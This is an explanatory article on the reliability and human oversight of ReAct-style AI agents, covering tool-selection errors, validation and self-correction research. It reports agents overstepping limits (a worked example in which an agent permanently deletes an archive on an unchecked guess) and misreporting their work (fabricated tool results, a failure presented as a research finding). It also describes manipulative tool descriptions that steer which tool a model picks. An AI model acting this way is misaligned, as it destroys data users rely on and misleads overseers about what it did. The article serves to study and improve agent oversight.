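# Reliability and human oversight of ReAct-style AI agents: loops, compounding errors and checkpoints

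## What is a ReAct-style agent?

A ReAct-style agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by alternating written reasoning with actions, such as searching the web or running a command, and reading the result of each action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton University and Google, introduced the design, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Most agents that write software or answer customers now use some version of it. Their reliability is a concern because a single model picks the tools, evaluates the results and decides when the work is finished. One error can therefore affect every later step and lead to an action that nobody can reverse.

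### Models, tools and the loop

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Software first converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model then generates its reply one token at a time. The model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Every model has a context window, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines as the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call to the model can use.

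On its own, a model can only write text. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a search, a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a database write. Developers describe each tool's name, purpose and required values in the context. For example, the shell tool in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model only writes the request. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, executes the request and adds the output to the context.

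Each step of an agent has three parts: a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action (its tool call), and an observation (what the tool returns). The harness then calls the model again with the longer record, and this repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to that final reply.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a short example in its developer documentation. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, opens the two relevant files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that all three now pass. Larger jobs can take dozens of tool calls in sequence.

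The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must send it any earlier context it needs. Bolin explains that Codex sends the full history each time, so each new prompt begins with the previous one. A wrong inference recorded at the second step is still in the prompt at the twentieth, unless the harness has shortened the history in between.

### The formal version

Yao and colleagues describe the design in the notation of decision-making research. At time $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of possible actions. It follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each action a probability depending on the context:

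$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The context here is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Without written reasoning, the policy must get from that record to the right action in a single jump, which is hard when the connection takes several inferences. ReAct enlarges the set of actions:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so writing any piece of text now counts as an action. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$, called a thought, does not affect the external environment and returns no observation. It only extends the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

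Therefore, only a member of $A$, not a thought, can delete a file or send a message. But the policy reads the context, so a false thought can alter the probability of every later action. Yao and colleagues describe a run in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, that failed after the model wrote a thought containing an invented fact. The agent completed the task when a person removed the false sentence and added hints to a later thought. This is a single case, and researchers have since questioned how much the written reasoning contributes in general.

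Because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, a system would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM-540B, a model already trained on a large amount of text, and did no further training for their main experiments. They put a few worked examples with human-written thoughts in the context, and the model continued the pattern. Some thoughts broke a question into parts or extracted a fact from a page. Others did arithmetic or proposed a different search after a poor result.

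### The original experiments

Two of the four tests in the 2022 paper involved factual knowledge. HotpotQA poses questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer, and FEVER presents claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The agent had three actions: search for a page and read its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The model could therefore end a run at any step, up to a limit of seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER.

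| Method, with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning alone | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best purpose-trained system at the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct scored higher than reasoning alone on FEVER and slightly lower on HotpotQA, and combining the two did better than either. On HotpotQA, the best combination started with ReAct and, if it ran out of steps, took a majority vote over 21 reasoning-only answers. On FEVER, the best combination started with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer got at least half the votes. ReAct's gains were larger in tasks that consist mostly of acting. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 45% for actions alone. In a simulated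 web shop, it chose a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% for actions alone and 59.6% for human experts.

Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, 50 successes and 50 failures for each of ReAct and reasoning alone.

| Cause of failure on HotpotQA | ReAct (%) | Reasoning alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47 | 16 |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23 | not applicable |
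| Hallucination (invented reasoning or facts) | 0 | 56 |
| Correct answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29 | 28 |

Access to Wikipedia changed the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes. None of ReAct's sampled failures involved invented facts, but the model reasoned badly about what it had found and frequently repeated the same thoughts and actions. Uninformative search results also tended to disrupt its reasoning. With only 50 failures sampled per method, the 47% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. ReAct still hallucinated in some successful runs, 6% of which contained invented reasoning or facts, compared with 14% for reasoning alone.

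Yao and colleagues limited these agents to Wikipedia and simulated environments, where they could not edit articles or buy real products. They warned that an agent with wider access might take harmful actions.

### What today's agents keep

The loop has hardly changed. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent programs and found a variation of ReAct in every one. Nearly all the programs were built for coding, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool. Its reported scores on a standard programming benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the developers measured the scores with different models and on different dates.

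AI systems usually choose the same design when they build agents. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built customer-service agents, and 92% of the results were a single model in a tool loop. This choice reflects habit more than the design's merit. In one set of telephone-company tasks, a one-line hint to sort requests by intent and review tool calls raised the score from 31% to 67%.

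The context still grows with every step, at a rate that depends on the harness. *kw-bench* (2026) compared four agent programs that share the same basic loop and recorded between 277,000 and 6.78 million characters of tool output returned to the model. When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses replace older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

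The model also still decides when to stop. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical". The model requests a tool, and the harness executes the call and then calls the model again. It makes no separate calls for planning, evaluation or checking that the task is complete. In unattended mode, if the model stops without marking the task complete, the harness inserts a message telling it to keep working, but the model still judges whether the work is complete.

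### What has changed

In 2022 the model learned the format of a tool call from a few examples in its context. Developers now train models to call tools, and each call is structured data with fixed fields for the tool's name and arguments. Yao and colleagues had already found that a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 3,000 successful runs, outperformed a version with 62 billion under every prompting method they tried. Laboratories also design tools for their own models. Codex's tools for editing and searching files rely on the tool format of OpenAI's models, and the agent could not call them in the *kw-bench* tests, which paired Codex with a model from outside OpenAI.

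Thoughts have become longer and harder to see. OpenAI says that its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, some of them between tool calls, and that developers cannot see them through its API. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2, the API hides the text by default, and developers who request it get a summary written by another model. Yao and colleagues saw it as an advantage of ReAct that people could inspect and edit the thoughts, but an overseer of these commercial models can no longer read the full reasoning or correct it in place.

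Agents also no longer always alternate between one thought and one action. Many harnesses let a model request several tools at once. GPT-5.6 can also write a small program that calls a series of tools and passes results between them. OpenAI recommends this for work that does not need the model to make a new judgment at each step.

Finally, the models are far stronger, and their tools can do more. PaLM-540B answered about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly. By the spring of 2026, the developers of four coding agents had reported solving 69% to 78% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from software projects. An agent that repairs software must be able to edit files and run commands, and it can also do damage with those permissions.

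### An example: deleting old backups

Suppose an administrator tells an agent that a server's disk is nearly full and asks it to free space by deleting old backups. The agent has one tool that runs read-only commands, such as listing files, one that moves files to slower storage elsewhere, and one that deletes files permanently. The run takes six steps.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation | What rests on the model |
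|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what is filling the disk. | Measure disk use | 480 of 500 GB in use, 410 GB of it backups | Choosing a tool |
| 2 | See which backups are old. | List the backups by date | 40 nightly backups (230 GB) and a folder from 2023 named "archive" (180 GB) | Choosing a tool |
| 3 | The archive is the oldest item, and the nightly backups should cover the same data. Check that nothing is using it. | Look for programs with the archive open | None | Judging a result: "not open now" becomes "not needed" |
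| 4 | The archive is safe to remove. | Delete the archive permanently | Deletion complete | Choosing deletion over moving; **possible lasting harm** |
| 5 | Confirm that it worked. | Measure disk use | 300 of 500 GB in use | Judging its own work, by free space alone |
| 6 | The task is done. | None; the model tells the administrator that it freed 180 GB by deleting old backups | None; the run ends | Deciding to stop |

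Suppose the archive held the only copy of a former customer's records. The first three steps only read from the server, so the administrator could still have stepped in without any loss. But at step 3 the model writes that the nightly backups should cover the same data, which it never checks, and at step 4 it treats this guess as fact. The deletion is irreversible, yet the harness executes it the same way as the listing at step 2. The measurement at step 5 shows only that there is more free space, not whether the right folder was deleted.

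The same model chose the tools, interpreted the results, declared the archive safe to remove, checked its own work and ended the run. Developers can set a harness to block certain tool calls or wait for a person's approval, but the basic loop does neither. Without such a setting, the administrator first learns of the deletion from the final message, after the records are gone.

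## How does an agent choose a tool, and why does it choose wrongly?

In the disk example, the agent deleted the archive when it could have moved it to slower storage. The model's only information about the delete and move tools came from text in its context.

### One tool call, in order

The harness first puts the list of tools in the context. Each entry has a name, a description and an argument schema, which formally lists the values the tool accepts, their types and which are required. The deletion tool might be named `delete_file`, with the description "Permanently deletes a file or folder" and one required argument, `path`. Developers write some entries themselves and get others from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools.

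Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, represent a tool as

$$t_i = \langle name_i, desc_i, schema_i, impl_i \rangle$$

where $impl_i$ is the code that does the work. The model sees the other three parts, $M_i$, but never the code. Given a request $q$, it either calls no tool or selects

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t_i} P(t_i \mid q, M_i)$$

which is the tool with the highest probability given the request and the entries. This is an idealisation, since the rest of the context also affects the probabilities. But it shows why a misleading description does so much damage: the model cannot compare it with the code.

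The model then generates the call, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data. Some APIs restrict the output to fit the schemas, while some harnesses only describe the tools in the prompt and ask for JSON. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments, and a validator may compare them with the schema. If the call passes, the harness executes it and returns the result, or an error message, as text.

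### What validation can and cannot catch

In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026), the validator rejects a call if no tool has that name, if an argument is undeclared or missing, or if a value has the wrong type or falls outside the permitted range. These checks need only the list of tools, and they establish only that a call is well formed. A call to `delete_file` with the path of the archive passes all of them, even if it is the wrong call.

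Iyer also scripted 400 calls that sent one tool's arguments to another tool. The validator passed 61 of them (15%) because the two tools had compatible fields. In a catalogue modelled on real APIs, where fewer tools shared field names, 1.5% passed.

Most of the invalid tool calls that coding agents make still follow the tool's schema. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, and confirmed that 9,595 of the 120,801 calls were invalid. Only 12.7% of the invalid calls violated a tool's schema. Another 43.3% involved files, paths or folders that were not where the model assumed, and 41.9% involved missing Python modules or names. In one case, the model tried to import `env` from a module that contained only `Env`.

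### Five kinds of wrong choice

| Error | Example with the full disk | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that does not exist | The model calls `wipe_disk`, which nobody installed | Yes |
| Choosing the wrong tool | It deletes the archive instead of moving it | No |
| Giving wrong arguments | It asks for the folder `/backup`, but the folder is `/backups` | Only if the type or field is wrong |
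| Calling when no call is needed | It searches the web for the number of megabytes in a gigabyte | No |
| Failing to call when a call is needed | It reports the free space without measuring it | No, because there is no call to check |

No study measures all five errors on the same models and tasks, so the rates below are not directly comparable.

### Tools that do not exist

Iyer gave ten models 60 prompts each, written to provoke invalid calls, under two conditions. The models named non-existent tools 34 times in 600 attempts when they wrote unrestricted JSON, and three times when the API enforced the schemas. All three errors with enforcement came from models with about 8 billion parameters. Without enforcement, even Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, invented a tool called `wipe_disk`. These results may overstate the benefit of enforcement, because some models often declined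 to act. Claude Opus 4.8 made no invalid calls with enforcement, but it made no call at all on 70% of the prompts.

Agents sometimes invent a tool when no suitable one is available. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests this by asking for the current time in a town without providing any tools, or by asking about the weather and providing only a calculator. It links training for stronger reasoning to more invented tools.

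### The wrong tool

The most detailed error counts come from deep-search agents, which look for obscure facts through long series of web searches. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the model MiroThinker-30B one tool for searching and one for fetching pages. Over about 400 tasks from four benchmarks, it took 19,574 steps, of which 7,242 were faulty.

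| Fault | Steps | Share of faulty steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool unsuited to the job, such as a web address typed into a text search | 2,597 | 35.9 |
| Wrong source for the subject, such as a general search when the task needs a specialised one | 2,030 | 28.0 |
| Website blocked the agent | 1,127 | 15.6 |
| Non-existent tool name | 647 | 8.9 |
| Irrelevant or garbled search query | 542 | 7.5 |
| Unreadable call or invalid arguments | 120 | 1.7 |
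| Other | 179 | 2.5 |

The model usually formatted tool calls correctly, but it often chose badly even with only two tools. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 judged whether each call suited its purpose. The share of faulty steps is also a poor predictor of whether the agent answers correctly. On the GAIA benchmark, 72% of steps were faulty, but the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 25% of steps were faulty, and it answered 17% correctly. BrowseComp's questions are harder, and an agent can often recover from a misdirected search.

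Connecting several MCP servers can also confuse an agent, because two servers may offer tools with the same name. Iyer recorded 154 faulty calls when the ten models used a merged list of tools. In 114 of them, the model requested a tool that more than one server offered without specifying which server to use. Claude Opus 4.8 made a faulty call on 57% of these prompts. When the server is unclear, the harness must guess or refuse, and a wrong guess could send a `delete_file` request to an untrusted server.

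### Wrong arguments

In the SWE-agent runs, 46.6% of failed runs contained at least one invalid call, compared with 32.3% of successful ones. But the failed runs were almost twice as long, and the gap per call was smaller, with 8.2% of calls invalid in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. When an agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command successfully.

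These errors produced a visible failure, but an argument that is wrong and still valid may do more harm, because the tool returns a normal-looking answer to a different question. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this by changing one argument in an agent's first call, such as London to Manchester in a weather request. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and the validator rejected none, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The tools were simulated, and most of the models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer agents may notice such errors more often.

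### Unneeded and missing calls

Models often use tools for questions they could answer without them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 tool uses on simple questions. Unneeded calls add cost and delay, and can make the answer worse. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of the seven models made redundant calls and performed worse. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) found that automatic access to MCP tools lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 9.5%.

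Even an unused tool can interfere with a model's answers. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests 500 paired questions, with and without a related but unnecessary tool, and finds that a model may fail a question when the tool is present but answer it correctly when the tool is absent. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also suppressed some necessary tool calls.

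In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in 18 test environments. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also discouraged necessary ones. They also found that the models already had information about whether a tool was needed but did not act on it. A method that used this information directly cut calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

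Models differ in whether they more often call an unsuitable tool or fail to call a suitable one. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a benchmark that measures both kinds of error. GPT-5-mini scored 73.0% at not calling a tool when none was suitable, but only 43.8% at calling one when it was. Gemini-3-Flash scored 67.0% and 75.0% on the same two measures. The scores for calling a tool are all multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests this part of the test has very few questions.

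An agent may report the result of a tool call that never happened. Gurram found this in between 0% and 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness causes much of this problem. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs without a tool call, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the action, so the user received the model's guess at the result.

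### Misreading a correct result

A model can draw the wrong conclusion even when a tool works properly. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent, built on Qwen3-32B, that was asked about quality problems at a bonding station. The model searched the database for a station called "BOND-1", which did not exist. The database correctly returned no rows, and the agent reported excellent quality with no recorded failures, although the real station had the highest rate of problem reports on its line that week.

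The agent invented an argument and then misread the result. The tool returned an empty table both when a station had no failures and when the station did not exist. A lookup that returns one record and hides a second match is misleading in a similar way. If the schema had listed the real station names, a validator could have rejected the call. In a later experiment with 72 calls and no such restriction, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers.

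Models also overlook evidence they have already retrieved. Yu and colleagues found this error in 50 of MiroThinker-30B's roughly 400 runs and in six of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini had less evidence to overlook because it more often stopped searching too early.

### The number of tools

Agents usually choose tools less accurately as the list of tools grows. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model given the full list chose correctly 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. Longer lists also take up more of the context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup where 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens.

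The decline depends on more than the number of tools. Earlier studies summarised in *From REST to MCP* (2025) report losses of 7% to 85% as catalogues grow. Similarity between the tools probably explains part of this range. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied the choice between packaged skills and attributes falling accuracy mainly to how easily the skills are confused. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) gives the example of two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, where the unsuitable one can displace the right one.

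A common remedy is to have a search program select a shortlist of tools before the model chooses. In the cloud study, this gave 81.6% accuracy with 3,616 tools, far more than would fit in the context. But the model cannot choose a tool that the search program has left out. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed shortlist of five tools with one whose length varied with the request. On one benchmark, the fixed list contained the right tool slightly more often (64.7% against 61.9%). But it always missed tools that the search program had ranked sixth or lower, while the variable list found 16.7% of those ranked between sixth and twentieth. In a separate test of the final choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with variable lists and 87.1% with fixed lists of five.

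### The wording of descriptions

Many published tool descriptions are poor. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them. In 3,449, the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, and 3,093 did not describe what the tool returned. When they altered descriptions in controlled tests, how clearly a description stated the tool's function had the largest effect on the model's choices (11.6%), followed by its accuracy (8.8%). When servers with equivalent functions competed, one with a description that met their standard was selected 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

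A tool's description can also attract calls without being informative. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) added a sentence to a tool's description claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool with the original description. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) argues that developers should treat a tool's entry as an instruction to the model, covering when to use the tool, its side effects and how to handle its errors.

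### Aegis: changing the tools and keeping the model

If poor interfaces cause bad choices, better interfaces should help even when the model stays the same. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aegis* with 50 tasks from each of five areas: airline bookings, retail orders, file management, customer-relations data and medical records. They used 30 tasks per area to study failures and the other 20 to test their remedies. They ran GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, with limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task.

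The researchers analysed 142 failed runs containing 3,656 turns between the agent and its environment. They divided each task into subtasks and classified each run by the first subtask that failed. In exploration failures, which made up 27% to 30% of the total depending on the model, the agent did not gather the information it needed. In exploitation failures, it had the information but used it wrongly. The remaining runs ran out of turns or tokens.

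They then changed what the existing tools returned or allowed, without adding tools or altering the model or its prompts. The table gives the number of failures for GPT-4.1 on the 150 tasks analyzed.

| Failure | Example | Change to the environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: missed information | Treating part of a patient's record as the whole | The tool states how many records exist and how many it has returned | 13 | 2 |
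| Exploration: lost its place | Running a command in the wrong folder | The tool confirms the new folder and lists its contents | 3 | 1 |
| Exploitation: mishandled tool output | Miscalculating an average | The tool also returns sorted or calculated results | 14 | 6 |
| Exploitation: misapplied a rule | Changing a booking that the airline's rules protect | The tool blocks forbidden changes and marks permitted ones | 4 | 4 |
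| Exploitation: ignored the user's instruction | Creating a file with the wrong content | None | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | Copying over 200 cases into the next call | The tool also performs the likely next call and returns both results | 12 | 8 |
| Total | | | 53 | 32 |

Across the three models, average success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the area. The gain was 11.8 points on the tasks used to design the changes and 7.0 points on unseen tasks. The second figure is the better estimate and amounts to about 21 more successes in 300 runs. Costs fell by 7% to 18% overall but rose by about 30% in the medical tasks, where agents now read more of the records.

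Removing one kind of failure sometimes exposed another. GPT-4.1's ten medical failures from missed information all disappeared, but four medical runs then ran out of tokens. Failures to follow the user's instructions rose from seven to eleven, because more runs got far enough for those instructions to matter.

### Is the model or the interface at fault?

The medical failures are the clearest example of errors caused by the interface. The tool returned partial records by default, the agent often treated them as complete, and a short notice about the missing records solved the problem. The cause of the arithmetic errors is less clear. GPT-4.1 had the right numbers but miscalculated, and the revised tool did the calculation for it. Yet when Song and colleagues gave the model only the numbers, it consistently got the answer right. They attribute the errors to irrelevant material in the context,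 which a simpler interface could reduce and a stronger model might ignore.

Other experiments kept the same model but changed the harness. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3% with their harness, mainly because structured calls reduced parsing failures. But the same harness lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on a retail benchmark from 81.1% to 45.6%, so no single interface suits every model. Gurram reports that Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with a text-based format and in 93.5% with its native format.

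How often an agent invents a tool result also depends on the model. Gurram's harness had a flaw that let a reply end the run before its action took place. Both models ran under it, but GPT-4o never invented a tool result, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in at least 38.5% of runs.

Ordinary software bugs also cause failures. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 28.0% to mismatched data formats and 21.9% to changes in other software the projects relied on. Only 11 of the faults concerned the tool call itself. They sampled problems that developers reported or fixed in code, so the study would miss most cases in which a model chose the wrong tool.

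Developers can usually change the interface more easily than the model. Song and colleagues recommend improving the interface first and fine-tuning the model only if that is not enough. Their changes also raised the score of xLAM-2 8B, a model already fine-tuned for tool use, by 8.8 points on the unseen tasks.

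## Can an agent tell when its own reasoning is wrong?

In the disk example, the agent checked its work by measuring the free space, but that measurement could not reveal its mistake. An agent can evaluate itself in three ways, which differ in whether the model gets new information.

| Kind of self-evaluation | Example with the full disk | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a tool result and revising | The model opens the archive, finds records that the nightly backups lack, and changes its plan | Yes, from the server |
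| Criticising its own output | The model rereads its claim that the nightly backups cover the same data and asks itself whether this is true | None |
| Reporting confidence | The model states that it is 95% sure the archive is safe to delete | None |

Let $Y$ be a fact about the server, such as whether the archive is the only copy. When the model writes a critique $k$, the text depends on the context $c_t$, the model's fixed parameters and chance. For a given context, the critique therefore contains no further information about $Y$:

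$$I(Y; k \mid c_t) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A new observation $o_{t+1}$ comes from the server itself, so $I(Y; o_{t+1} \mid c_t)$ can be greater than zero.

Self-criticism can still help when the model has the information it needs but makes a mistake in using it, such as an arithmetic error. However, an agent cannot learn what is in an unopened folder by criticizing its own reasoning. It has to use a tool, and it may still misread the result, as the factory agent did when it took an empty table as proof of excellent quality.

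### Do the thoughts guide the actions?

Correcting a thought is useful only if thoughts influence what the agent does next. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether they do in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, using ALFWorld, the household game from the original ReAct experiments. They changed the two worked examples in the prompt but not the games.

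| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts, such as advice to take a deep breath | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Two failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Both examples from a different type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

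The figures are percentages of games completed. Moving the reasoning to the start helped all three GPT models, and placebo thoughts worked about as well for them as the original ones. Claude Opus did worse with both changes. It played only 60 games per version, as did GPT-4, and completed four fewer when the reasoning was moved, which chance could easily explain. With placebo thoughts it completed 16 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance, so the content of the thoughts probably did matter for that model.

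The type of example mattered far more than the thoughts. When both examples came from a different type of task, every model nearly always failed, even though the tasks shared most of their actions. Replacing 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples.

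*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a later version of the study, added a comparison with no thoughts. A newer release of GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the games without thoughts and 26.7% with them, while Claude Opus completed 43.3% without them and 56.6% with them. Yao and colleagues had also found a benefit with PaLM, so the value of prompted thoughts seems to have varied by model. The researchers repeated their tests in the simulated web shop, but no model completed more than 8% of the purchases with any version of the prompt, which leaves little room for comparison.

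These results come from models that copied a style of reasoning from examples in their prompts. Current models rarely need such examples because developers train them to reason, usually through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) reported that this training raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to re-examine its earlier steps without being told to.

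The finding that thoughts are nearly interchangeable therefore does not hold for trained models, at least in mathematics. But DeepSeek's gain comes from the training as a whole and does not show that each written thought determines the next action. The warning about imitation still applies to any agent tested only on tasks that resemble its examples.

### The case for self-correction

Shinn and colleagues (2023) made the optimistic case in *Reflexion*, which extended ReAct with a memory of past failures. After each attempt at a task, an evaluator reports whether the agent failed. If it did, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the harness adds to the context for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 games over repeated trials. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

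Most of this success depended on outside signals. In ALFWorld, the environment showed whether the agent had completed the game, and simple rules detected repeated actions. In programming, the model wrote its own tests, and a computer ran them. Shinn and colleagues removed the tests in an experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The model solved 60% of the problems without Reflexion and 68% with full Reflexion, but only 52% when it reflected without tests.

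The quality of the signal also mattered. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, slightly below GPT-4's 80.1%. Faulty code passed the tests the model wrote far more often on MBPP than on HumanEval, so the agent sometimes stopped with a wrong program.

Reflexion also requires a task that can be restarted. A game or a programming exercise resets after each failure, but an administrator cannot rerun the disk job after the agent has permanently deleted the archive.

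### The case against it

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models could correct their answers without outside feedback. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and then answered again. On 200 school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a common-sense test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, as it abandoned many correct answers.

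The researchers also explained why some earlier studies had found better results. Those studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems, but an agent at work doesn't have the correct answers to check against.

A short calculation shows why review is especially risky for a strong model. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the chance that review repairs a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Accuracy after review is

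$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)r$$

Review helps only if $(1-a)r > ab$, or equivalently

$$\frac{r}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To raise its accuracy by revising its answers, a model that starts at 50% only has to repair wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5%, the repair rate must be more than 21 times the breaking rate. The same condition applies to an agent's steps, so if 95% are already correct, the repair rate must be more than 19 times the breaking rate.

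### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can improve that ratio through training. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each mathematics problem twice, and rewarded it for a correct second answer and for improving on the first. Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

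This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding. The trained model receives no feedback when it revises its answer, but it received a lot during training, when a program compared its answers with the correct ones. From this feedback, it learned which mistakes it tends to make and how to fix them. Such training works best where a program can easily check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Even extensive training of this kind would not teach an agent whose records are in a particular archive.

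*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) suggests that many models can recognise a mistake but do not check their own text for it. Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, 14 models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap.

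These models were least likely to object to errors in their own output, which is how an agent's earlier thoughts appear in its context. Asking an agent to verify its own work has limits in long runs because it does not fix self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

### What agents did with evidence in 2026

By 2026, agents could run experiments for days and had plenty of outside signals, but they still misinterpreted some of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. The agent set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

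The empty answers were an outside signal that something was wrong. To use that signal, the agent had to consider that it might be at fault, but it chose an explanation that assumed its setup was sound. This is a single case, but a reader of the final report could easily have believed the finding.

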